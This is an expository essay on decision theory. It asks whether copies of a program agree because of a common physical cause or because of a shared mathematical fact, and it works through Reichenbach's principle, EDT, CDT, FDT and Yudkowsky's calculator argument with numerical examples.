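# Whether copies of a program agree through a common cause or through a shared mathematical fact

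## Two computers, one program, and the theories that disagree about them

Suppose one person in Paris and another in Tokyo enter 6288 + 1048 into their calculators. Anyone who sees 7336 on the Paris display can be almost certain that the Tokyo display also shows 7336, even though neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use this sum as their recurring example in *Functional Decision Theory*, and note that the inference is not quite certain because a cosmic ray might hit a circuit and corrupt one of the answers.

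On one account, the connection between the displays is an ordinary correlation with a common physical cause, the history that put the same program on both machines. In functional decision theory, both outputs instead depend on a single mathematical fact, the value of the function that the machines compute.

For calculators the difference hardly matters, because both accounts predict the same displays. It starts to matter when the program is a decision procedure and an agent who runs it asks what would happen if she acted otherwise. If only a shared history links her to her copy, she can suppose a different choice for herself while holding the copy's choice fixed. But if both choices depend on the value of one function, supposing a different choice for herself means supposing a different one for the copy too. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, disagree on this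 point.

### Causal graphs

Both accounts draw on the vocabulary of causal modelling. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The arrows never form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and the presence of meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks. Each dependency has an equation, such as Flame = Gas level × Igniter. A variable is downstream of the knob if a path of arrows leads from the knob to it, so the flame is downstream of the knob but the igniter is not.

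Two events are positively correlated when they happen together more often than they would by chance, so that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B). A falling barometer and a storm are correlated in this way because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. The pressure drop is a common cause, meaning an earlier event or state that influences two later events, neither of which influences the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956 after his death, held as a general principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that accounts for the correlation.

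A common cause C accounts for a correlation between A and B when it screens off A from B, meaning that once one knows C, learning A gives no further information about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill with probability 0.17, and both are ill with probability 0.073, about two and a half times the 0.0289 that independent illnesses would give. The correlation disappears once the stage manager knows that the food was bad. She then puts the chance that the leading man is ill at 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when she hears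 that the leading lady is ill.

The causal Markov condition extends this idea from three events to a whole graph. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. In the grill example, someone who knows the height of the flame and knows that the meat is on learns nothing more about dinner from hearing where the knob stands. The condition is an assumption, but Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that it holds whenever each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and an error term, provided that the error terms are independent of one another. Its recognised exceptions include measurements on entangled particles and variables that overlap in what they stand for. For example, if X, Y and Z are independent quantities, the sums X + Y and Y + Z will still be correlated, without any causal relation between them. Much of the dispute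 between the two accounts is about whether two runs of one program satisfy the condition.

The last tool is intervention, written do(X = x), which means setting a variable in the graph to a value, cutting the arrows into it and recomputing only what lies downstream. Suppose a grill's knob and flame are both on high. A cook who sees the flame go low should infer that somebody has turned the knob down, but a cook who produces a low flame by some outside means, such as the encyclopedia's example of kerosene and a match, should infer nothing about the knob. In the graph, do(Flame = low) replaces the flame's equation with the value "low", so the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high. Similarly, forcing down the mercury in a barometer doesn't cause a storm.

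### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over whether an agent should treat her own act as something she observes or as something she sets. An EDT agent chooses the act on which, taken as evidence, the expected outcome is best. A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In a notation close to that of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, the quantities that the agents maximise are:

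EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s runs over the possible states of the world, and u(a, s) is how good the agent finds the outcome of doing a in state s. The formulas differ only in the probability. Causal decision theorists also write their formula in other ways, some older than the do notation, but the do version is the easiest to compare with its rivals. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, places the same difference one step earlier, in how an agent sets up her table of states. Everyone agrees that the states should be independent of the acts, but EDT takes this to mean probabilistic independence and CDT causal independence.

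A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the formulas. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot tell when. The deficiency raises both her probability of eating a banana and her probability of getting a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9, but bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 conditional on eating the banana and about 0.12 conditional on not eating it. By the EDT formula, eating is therefore worth about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. If she intervenes, she cuts the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 whether or not she eats, so eating is worth −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, and she should eat.

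Many philosophers count this against EDT. Its defenders reply that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she no longer believes that the deficiency governs her choice, so the banana is no longer evidence of the deficiency and the two formulas agree. The example is best used to illustrate the formulas, since it does not settle which of them is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). They regard an agent as carrying out a decision function, a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals as input and gives an action as output. An FDT agent chooses the output that would be best, counting everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, the relation between physical systems and a function they all compute. They distinguish it from coincidence using another pair of calculators, which both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had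 bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours do not depend on each other, whereas they maintain that the sums do.

FDT's method is close to CDT's. Both kinds of agent intervene on a graph, but a CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a logical node, a variable that stands for the output of a function. According to Levinstein and Soares, EDT agents act on some spurious correlations, while CDT agents dismiss as spurious some correlations they should act on.

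### Three problems

The twin prisoner's dilemma is the standard problem closest to the case of two computers. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms without contact, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Each agent is therefore $1,000 better off defecting, whatever the other does, but both do far better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

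In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

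The smoking lesion is a common-cause story set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and fatal lung cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies made a similar claim in the 1950s, blaming a genetic common cause for the correlation between smoking and cancer in the hope that people would keep smoking.

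The usual verdicts run as follows.

| | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | cooperate | take one box | do not smoke |
| CDT | defect | take both boxes | smoke |
| FDT | cooperate | take one box | smoke |

The EDT entries are for the theory in its simplest form; some refined versions have the agent smoke and take both boxes. The FDT row is unusual because it treats the twin and the predictor alike but the lesion differently. Anyone who thinks all three cases involve only a common cause will find that hard to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by arguing that the predictor uses an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, while a lesion doesn't model anything.

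### From Lewis to functional decision theory

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, in an article that already contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two problems are the same. He used the same sums of money that Yudkowsky and Soares later used. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Replacing "the other leaves his thousand" with "someone predicts that I leave mine" turns this into Newcomb's problem.

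Lewis closed that gap in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process goes on from which one could be made. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the predicament, and seeing what it does. An atom-for-atom copy would work, and so might "a pattern of bits in a computer". The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

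The replica need not be very reliable, either. If r is the ratio of the thousand to the million, the two conceptions of rationality give different answers when the agent's average estimate of the replica's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. Lewis sided with the causal view and thought it rational to take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were. His paper therefore supports treating twins and predictors as the same kind of problem, but not cooperating with either.

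In the 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined calculators on Mars and Venus, both computing 123 × 456, and argued that a causal graph needs extra, cause-like nodes for the unknown results of known computations. In another post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he described timeless decision theory as "a causality-based decision theory" and gave a reason for preferring intervention to inference. An agent might know that she always picks the most valuable option, that one option is worth 7, and that another is worth 6. If she supposes that she picks the option worth 6 and treats this as evidence, she must conclude that it is worth at least 7, which contradicts what she knows. Setting the choice by intervention avoids the contradiction because it cuts the link from the values of the options to her choice.

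Yudkowsky (2010) gave a fuller statement in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presenting the theory as an extension of causal networks in which the agent represents herself as one of several correlated computations. He claimed that it yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the causal answer in Solomon's problem, which is similar to the smoking lesion. The work came out of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had a partly practical motive. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that designers of smarter-than-human AI systems would need a better theory of choice than EDT or CDT, and they identified counterfactuals about logical facts as a promising line of research.

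FDT, as presented in the 2017 paper, is the successor to these proposals. It reached a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, with Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They write in the abstract that separate implementations of one function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". They grant that a full version of the theory would need an account of conditionals with logically impossible antecedents and a measure of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both to later work.

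## The agreement explained by a shared physical history

Reichenbach illustrated his common cause principle with two lamps in one room, an example Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. If both lamps go out at the same moment, the bulbs could have burned out by chance, but that is unlikely, so one looks for a blown fuse. Chance is similarly unlikely when two computers display the same long number, and the obvious place to look for a common cause is the history of the two machines.

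### From the master copy to the two displays

An engineer writes a program and saves it as a master copy. Technicians load one duplicate onto a machine in Paris and another onto a machine in Tokyo, and a client sends the same input to both. From then on, each machine runs by local physics. The charges in each part of the Paris machine respond to the charges next to them, and nothing that happens in Tokyo affects them. Eventually each machine displays an output.

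The causal graph for this story has two nodes at the top, the master copy M and the client's message S. Arrows run from M to the two stored copies, C₁ and C₂, and from S to the two received inputs, I₁ and I₂. In Paris, arrows run from C₁ and I₁ to the output O₁. In Tokyo, arrows run from C₂ and I₂ to the output O₂. No path of arrows leads from one output to the other. The equations are:

C₁ = copy(M, e₁), C₂ = copy(M, e₂)

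I₁ = send(S, d₁), I₂ = send(S, d₂)

O₁ = run(C₁, I₁, n₁), O₂ = run(C₂, I₂, n₂)

The small letters are error terms for copying mistakes (e), transmission mistakes (d) and hardware faults such as a cosmic ray strike (n). If the error terms are independent of one another, and M and S vary independently too, then by Pearl and Verma's theorem the graph satisfies the causal Markov condition. M and S together then screen off O₁ from O₂.

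Both output equations use the same function, run, because the two machines have the same kind of hardware, and that similarity also has a history. Yudkowsky includes such a history in his graph of two distant calculators, where a factory "located perhaps in Taiwan" is the common cause of their matching initial states. One could add a factory to the graph above in the same way.

The correlation disappears only when one knows both M and S. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Reichenbach gives an example with the same structure. Two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, usually take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington, but both dislike full trains and like a dining car. Their choices are correlated, and they remain correlated when one learns only that the train is full, because the dining car still affects both men. The correlation disappears once one knows both facts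 about the train. Similarly, someone who knows which program the two machines run, but not what input the client sent, can still learn about the Tokyo display by looking at the Paris one. Reichenbach stated his principle for a single common cause that either happens or does not, so the commuters violate the principle as he worded it. The usual repair is to allow several common causes and require that the effects be independent given every combination of the causes' values.

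### A worked example with two firmwares

The probabilities are easier to see if the input stays fixed and only the program is uncertain. Suppose a factory ships devices in pairs. For each pair, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to load both devices with firmware (the program built into a device) A or both with firmware B. When someone presses the button, a device outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if it has firmware A and 0.1 if it has firmware B, and otherwise outputs 0. The noise in one device is independent of the noise in the other.

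Each device then outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the two were independent, both would output 1 with probability 0.25. The actual probability is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41.

| Observer knows | Each outputs 1 | Both output 1 | Product of the separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither firmware nor outputs | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| firmware is A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
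| firmware is B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Once the observer knows the firmware, the last two columns agree and the outputs are no longer correlated. Before the observer knows it, seeing the first device output 1 raises the probability that the pair has firmware A from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the second device outputs 1 therefore rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The observer reasons back from one output to the firmware and then forward to the other output, although nothing physical travels along that route.

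The example meets all four of the conditions that Reichenbach placed on a common cause. The outputs are independent given A, they are independent given the absence of A, and A makes each of the two outputs more probable than it would be otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these conditions entail the correlation mathematically. Its size is easy to work out. If q is the probability of firmware A, and a and b are the probabilities of outputting 1 under A and B, then

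P(both output 1) − P(first outputs 1) × P(second outputs 1) = q(1 − q)(a − b)².

Here that is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, the gap between 0.41 and 0.25. The correlation is larger when the firmware makes more difference to the output, and it is zero when we know for certain which firmware the devices have.

However, the four conditions are not enough to identify a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that some things that satisfy them are not common causes, and that some common causes do not satisfy them. Suppose the factory labels each pair with a sticker naming its firmware. The sticker screens off the outputs exactly as well as the firmware does, but swapping the stickers changes neither output. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would happen under intervention or how the factory works.

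A single match is weak evidence of a shared history too. Devices with unrelated firmware would also agree half the time in this example, and *The Causal Structure of the World* notes that improbable coincidences sometimes happen by chance. Reichenbach's principle applies to a correlation that holds across many cases. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of two coins in widely separated places that produce the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand flips, which he says nobody would accept as just an unexplained correlation.

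Finally, suppose a technician rewires the first device so that it outputs 1 regardless of its firmware. This is an intervention, do(O₁ = 1), and it cuts the arrow from the firmware to the first output. The probability that the second device outputs 1 stays at 0.5, whereas it would have been 0.82 if the technician had only observed the first device outputting 1. EDT treats an agent's own act as an observation and uses 0.82, while CDT treats it as an intervention and uses 0.5.

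### The same devices without noise

Real computers are much more reliable than these devices, so suppose instead that firmware A always outputs 1 and firmware B always outputs 0. Each device now outputs 1 with probability 0.5, and the two never disagree. Given firmware A, each outputs 1 with certainty, and the test for screening off becomes 1 = 1 × 1. The test holds only trivially, because an observer who knows the firmware is already certain of the second output, and learning the first cannot change that. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about conserved quantities such as total momentum. If each part of the system develops deterministically, the common cause principle holds "in the trivial sense that the prior determinants make everything else irrelevant".

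When there is no noise, the fact that something in the past screens off the two outputs does little to support the common-cause account. The same entry points out that in a deterministic system later events can always screen off a correlation, just as earlier ones can, so Reichenbach's principle fails insofar as it claims that typically no later event does so. Moreover, any two correlated events A and B in such a system have earlier events C and D that occur exactly when A and B do, and C and D together screen off A from B, whatever C and D are. For the two computers, C could be the last change of voltage in Paris before the display lights up, and D the corresponding change in Tokyo. Together they fix both outputs, but nobody would naturally call this pair of events in two cities a common cause.

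Interventions support calling the master copy a common cause better than screening off does. If the engineer had changed a line of the master copy before the technicians duplicated it, both outputs could have changed, whereas altering the Paris copy after duplication can change only the Paris output. Altering either of the last voltage changes also affects only one display. The master copy is therefore a common cause by this test, with or without noise.

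When everybody knows the program, the input and the resulting output, each copy's output has probability 1, and so does the combination of both outputs. This leaves no correlation for Reichenbach's principle to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from cooking. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both descend from mu'affar, a dish of battered fried fish that Moors cooked in thirteenth-century Iberia. Sephardic Jews took the recipe to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. It is reasonable to call mu'affar the common cause of the two dishes, but Reichenbach's principle does not apply, because the case involves no probabilities.

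A defender of the common-cause account can respond in two ways. She can get the probabilities from the programs the engineer might have written and the inputs the client might have sent. Or she can set Reichenbach's principle aside for the single case and rely on the history alone, as one does with the fish. Either response seems adequate for an observer who can work out what the program does. But Yudkowsky denies that the physical causes screen off the two displays from each other for an observer who knows the program and the input but has not computed the output.

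### Sealed envelopes and a recorded bit

Suppose a solicitor photocopies a letter and posts the two copies in sealed envelopes to heirs in different cities. The heir who opens hers first learns at once what the other will read. Opening her envelope doesn't affect the other letter, and the photocopying explains why the two match without any need for an abstract object. Yudkowsky makes the same observation about a matched pair of socks. If one sock is in a box at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, someone who sees that its partner is black can immediately deduce the colour of the distant sock, even though no influence travels faster than light.

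He also describes a version with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on paper and sends two sealed copies to Outer Mongolia and Neptune. A confederate in each place rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. If E is the number in the envelopes, and D with a subscript is each confederate's own roll, the sums are

Sum in Mongolia = E + D₁

Sum on Neptune = E + D₂

A sum of 10 in Mongolia and a sum of 4 on Neptune each have probability 1/12, but they can't occur together, because a sum of 10 needs an E of at least 4 and a sum of 4 needs an E of at most 3. A graph that leaves out E, the shared number, would make the sums independent and give the two results together a probability of 1/144. Adding E to the graph as a common cause corrects this mistake. Anyone who knows E learns nothing about the Neptune sum from hearing the one in Mongolia.

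This is the firmware example with different noise. In the noiseless version, a device generates a 0 or a 1 at random and stores it, and two machines later read and display the stored bit. Each displays 1 half the time. A second pair of machines runs copies of one program that computes the ten-thousandth binary digit of π. In both pairs, the two machines always agree without any contact between them. Tampering with one display does not affect the other, but changing the shared source early enough can change both.

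One difference is that the recorded bit exists before the first pair of machines reads it. The digit of π need not be stored anywhere in the second pair's shared past, because the master copy may contain only instructions, with each machine computing the digit itself. But a common cause doesn't have to contain or resemble its effects. Bad food, for example, can cause an illness without resembling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from linguistics, in which Latin "du" corresponds to Armenian "erk", as in "duo" and "erku", the words for "two". The sounds are nothing alike, but their correlation is still evidence that the languages descend from a common ancestor. By this standard, instructions that lead two machines to the same digit are as good a common cause as a record of the digit would be.

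The second difference, which is harder to dismiss, is that the random bit could have come out the other way with all the equipment unchanged, but the digit of π could not. Both machines in the first pair would have shown the opposite bit if the random device had produced it. For both machines in the second pair to show a different result, they would have to run a different program or have matching faults, or the mathematical fact itself would have to be different. Causal theorists consider only the changes to the program or the hardware, since those are physical events, while functional decision theorists also want to make sense of the change to the mathematical fact.

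This disagreement is about whether the result of the arithmetic should be a variable. In the equations for the two computers it isn't one, because the arithmetic is part of the function run, which is the same in every case that the graph covers. FDT's logical node makes it one. The envelopes and the recorded bit show that perfect agreement between distant machines is not a sufficient reason to introduce such a variable, since letters and socks agree perfectly without one, but they don't prove that the variable is useless. The argument for a logical node has to rest on something that computations have and letters lack, such as the fact that a machine with an entirely separate origin could compute the same digit.

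### Why causal decision theorists accept this account

The common-cause account refers only to files, cables, circuits and other things that take part in physical processes. Every arrow in its graph stands for a process somebody could inspect. The account also agrees with Penrose and Percival's law of conditional independence, a proposal in physics that the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. Reasoning that no influence travels faster than light, they proposed that events in two places will be uncorrelated once one fixes the state of a region of space and time that every influence from a shared past would have to cross to reach both places. The law has exceptions in quantum physics, but a causal theorist can reasonably expect it to hold for ordinary computers.

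The account also explains how the agreement came about. An investigator could follow the traces the duplication left, such as file dates and shipping records, from each machine back to the master copy. Yudkowsky holds that a good explanation of a correlation between two things should describe how one affects the other or identify something that affects both. He therefore keeps the factory in his graph of the calculators, but he adds a node for the result of the computation because he thinks the factory is not enough.

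Another advantage is that the account predicts when the agreement will fail. Suppose that, for one pair in ten, the factory makes a loading error and chooses the second device's firmware with a separate coin toss. In the noisy version, both devices then output 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.394. If the factory always used separate tosses, that probability would fall to 0.25. Similarly, if the Tokyo calculator receives 6288 + 1049 instead of 6288 + 1048, its display should differ from the one in Paris by 1.

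Shared mistakes are a useful test. If the master copy has a bug that drops a carry, both calculators will show the same wrong sum. Copying explains this agreement, but the true value of 6288 + 1048 does not. Functional decision theorists can reply that both calculators compute a function other than addition. That reply is consistent with their theory, but one has to examine the physical machines to find out which function it is.

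What matters for an agent's choice is that the graph has no arrow from her act to her twin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the general rule as a preference for efficacious acts, which produce good outcomes, over auspicious acts, which are merely signs of them. On this view, the twin's cooperation is related to the agent's own as cancer is to smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The program takes the place of the lesion, and the agent's act is a symptom of it.

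Suppose the two devices are the prisoners in Lewis's version of the dilemma, and an output of 1 means leaving the thousand dollars. Each prisoner gets a million if the other leaves his thousand. The probability that the two act alike is 0.82, well above 0.5005, the point past which Lewis's two conceptions of rationality disagree. For a prisoner who doesn't know the firmware, leaving the thousand is worth 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000 under EDT, and taking it is worth 0.18 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $181,000. Under CDT, the probability that the other prisoner leaves his thousand is the same in both calculations. If it is 0.5, leaving the thousand is worth $500,000 and taking it is worth $501,000.

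If the prisoner learns that the firmware is A, the other prisoner will leave his thousand with probability 0.9, and the first prisoner's own act provides no further evidence about it. Under both theories, leaving the thousand then has an expected value of $900,000 and taking it $901,000. A causal theorist can cite this as a reason to distrust the earlier EDT figures, because leaving the thousand looked better only when the common cause was unknown. Some theorists reply that an agent should choose as if she were setting the common cause herself, but that is different from choosing an act for its effects.

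Lewis thought that even if the copy were perfect, and the prisoners were certain that they would decide alike, each should take the thousand, because he will get his million or fail to get it regardless of what he does. Lewis later argued in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show why a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. But he does not mention a common cause in his argument about the prisoners, which requires only that neither prisoner's act affects the other's. That would also be true of two prisoners who resembled each other by chance, so a causal decision theorist could give up the common-cause account of why the copies agree and still take the thousand.

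## Why knowing the full physical state can leave the outputs correlated

The hardest case for the common-cause account is an observer who has examined both machines completely but hasn't worked out what they will display. Yudkowsky built his case for a logical node around such an observer. The fullest version is in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, where he was answering Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*. Drescher had wondered whether timeless decision theory just postulates the answer it favours in Newcomb's problem, by stipulating that altering one instance of a computation alters all the others. Yudkowsky replied that ordinary arithmetic already gives a reason to put all the instances under one node.

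### Calculators on Mars and Venus

A factory on Earth makes two calculators and sets both to compute 123 × 456. Before they leave, an observer learns the exact physical state of each, but she does not do the multiplication. One calculator then goes to Mars and the other to Venus. When she hears that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she concludes that the one on Venus does too, and she can conclude this before light could travel from one planet to the other.

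Yudkowsky contrasts this with two copies of a letter in sealed envelopes. If the observer reads the letter before anyone copies it, opening one envelope tells her nothing new about the other. She has also inspected the calculators' common source, but their outputs are still correlated.

This conflicts with d-separation, a standard rule for causal graphs that follows from the causal Markov condition. It implies that two variables are independent for an observer if neither causes the other, she knows the state of all their common ancestors, and she does not know the state of any common descendant. The last requirement is needed because learning about a common effect can create a correlation. Suppose a light comes on when exactly one of two coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who sees the light on and learns that the first coin landed heads can infer that the second landed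 tails.

If the graph contains only physical variables, the calculators meet all three requirements. Neither display affects the other, the observer has inspected everything the calculators inherited from the factory, and she has seen nothing that both displays influence. Her remaining uncertainty about the two displays should therefore be uncorrelated, but it is still correlated.

Yudkowsky keeps the rule but adds a variable to the graph for the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. This variable is a logical node, and the observer has not observed it. The news from Mars makes her more confident that the result is 56,088, and therefore more confident about the display on Venus. He invites anyone who disagrees to produce another causal graph that fits the same facts. Adding a physical variable from the calculators' past would not help, since the observer would already know its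 value or its effect on the two machines.

The observer is uncertain about the product even though it follows from what they already know, which is called logical uncertainty. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky gives the same argument with calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune that both multiply 678 by 987. He calls the extra variable the "Platonic" output of the calculation, but he disclaims belief in Platonic objects.

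### How much one display reveals about the other

To put numbers on the argument, suppose the observer has narrowed the product down to 56,088 or 56,086 and gives each a probability of 0.5. Each calculator shows the wrong one of the two with probability 0.01, independently of the other. Before any news arrives, she expects Venus to show 56,088 with probability

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

After Mars shows 56,088, the probability that this is the true product rises to 0.99. The probability that Venus shows it becomes

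0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

The probability that both calculators show 56,088 is 0.5 × 0.9802 = 0.4901, compared with 0.25 if the displays were independent. The structure is the same as in the firmware example, except that the unknown is the product instead of the firmware.

More calculators can report too. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines three calculators with a small random factor in their transistors, two of which show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086. With the numbers above, the probabilities of seeing this pattern are in the ratio

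0.99² × 0.01 : 0.01² × 0.99 = 99 : 1,

so the observer should give 56,088 a probability of 0.99. The dissenting calculator exactly cancels one of the other two.

| Displays seen so far | Product is 56,088 | Next calculator shows 56,088 | The same, for someone who knows the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| one 56,088 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.99 |
| two 56,088 | 0.9999 | 0.9899 | 0.99 |
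| two 56,088, one 56,086 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | 0.99 |

Yudkowsky takes this pattern as support for the node, because the displays behave like noisy reports of one underlying quantity. But he was not certain he had drawn the graph correctly. In a later exchange with Drescher, he suggested that a more principled graph would include uncertainty about which mathematical fact each calculator's display depends on, since a faulty gate can change which calculation the machine does.

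In the last column of the table, the probability for the next calculator is 0.99 in every row, and someone who knows the product learns nothing about one display from seeing the others.

### From calculators to agents

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky applies the argument to an agent called Andy, who faces a predictor that has a copy of his earlier state. Andy's state at 7 a.m. is an ancestor of both the Andy who chooses at 8 a.m. and the predictor's simulation of him. An observer who knows everything about Andy at 7 a.m., but has not worked out what someone in that state will choose, can still learn about either choice from the other. The causal Markov condition therefore fails for the physical graph, because it requires the two choices to be independent given the 7 a.m. state. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both Andy and the simulation.

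The observer may also be the agent herself. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* considers an agent who has read her own source code, and perhaps also the predictor's, which contains a copy of hers. She does not yet know what she will decide. She has inspected the shared physical origin of her act and the predictor's past act, and neither act causes the other. If the two acts are still correlated, they must have something in common that she has not observed. Yudkowsky identifies it as the output of the computation she is about to carry out.

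This answers part of Drescher's criticism by giving a reason for the node that doesn't involve Newcomb's problem. It doesn't settle what the agent should do, because a causal decision theorist can accept the node and treat it as one more common cause. If she intervenes on her physical act, the probabilities for the predictor's act don't change. To conclude that the agent should one-box, Yudkowsky also needs the agent to intervene on the node itself.

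### The omniscience objection

The main objection to the argument is that the leftover correlation comes from the observer's ignorance of the product and has nothing to do with the calculators. If she multiplies only the last digits, 3 × 6 = 18, she knows that the product ends in 8, which rules out 56,086. Her probability that Venus will show 56,088 is then 0.99, and the result from Mars no longer changes it. A few seconds of arithmetic have removed the correlation, though she has not touched either calculator or learned anything new about their physical state.

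Yudkowsky accepts that a logically omniscient reasoner, who knows every consequence of what she knows, would never have considered the displays correlated. She could work out from the calculators' physical state what each one will display, except for hardware faults, so the displays are independent for her if the faults are independent.

Someone who thinks of probabilities as chances or long-run frequencies can add that the Markov condition always held. Suppose the two calculators compute 123 × 456 a million times. Each shows 56,088 in about 99% of runs, and the Venus calculator is right equally often whether or not the Mars calculator is, so the displays are uncorrelated. If somebody enters a different multiplication each time, the displays will be correlated, but the input is an ordinary physical common cause, and the correlation disappears among runs with the same input. The frequencies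 give no reason to add a node for the product.

Pearl and Verma's theorem, which supports the condition, assumes that the probabilities are consistent with the functions in the graph, so that someone who is certain of a variable's direct causes and error term is also certain of its value. The observer of the calculators knows the program, the input and the hardware, but she assigns probability 0.5 to a number that, given these, could appear only through a fault. Her probabilities therefore don't satisfy this assumption, and their correlation is not a counterexample to the theorem.

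Yudkowsky's reply depends on using a causal graph as *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes, to split a correlated probability distribution into deterministic mechanisms and a set of uncorrelated unknowns. If the distribution consists of a limited reasoner's beliefs, the unknowns have to include the results of calculations she hasn't done, or they will be correlated. His conclusion is right if graphs are used this way, and the objection is largely a rejection of that use.

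The objection does succeed against the stronger conclusion that a map of physical influences needs a variable for an uncomputed product. By itself, the Mars and Venus argument shows only that a map of someone's beliefs needs one, which could be true even if a map of physical influences does not.

### An agent who cannot know the answer in advance

The observer of the calculators could have done the sum on paper. A deliberating agent is in a different position, because to deliberate is to work out the output of her decision procedure. If she first simulated the whole procedure to learn its output, the simulated agent would also start by simulating it, and so on without end. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* avoids this regress by having the agent suppose each possible output in turn, so she doesn't need to know the actual one.

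However careful she is, she can't have the knowledge that would remove the correlation between her act and her twin's until she has finished deliberating. A theory of rational choice is meant to guide her before then, so it seems wrong to dismiss her uncertainty just because an omniscient being would not share it.

The correlation still matters when she is nearly sure what she will do. Suppose the twins never make errors and she gives probability q to the output "cooperate". The probability that both cooperate then exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by q(1 − q), which falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to 0.0099 at q = 0.99. But EDT uses conditional probabilities, and for every q strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that her twin cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates and 0 given that she defects.

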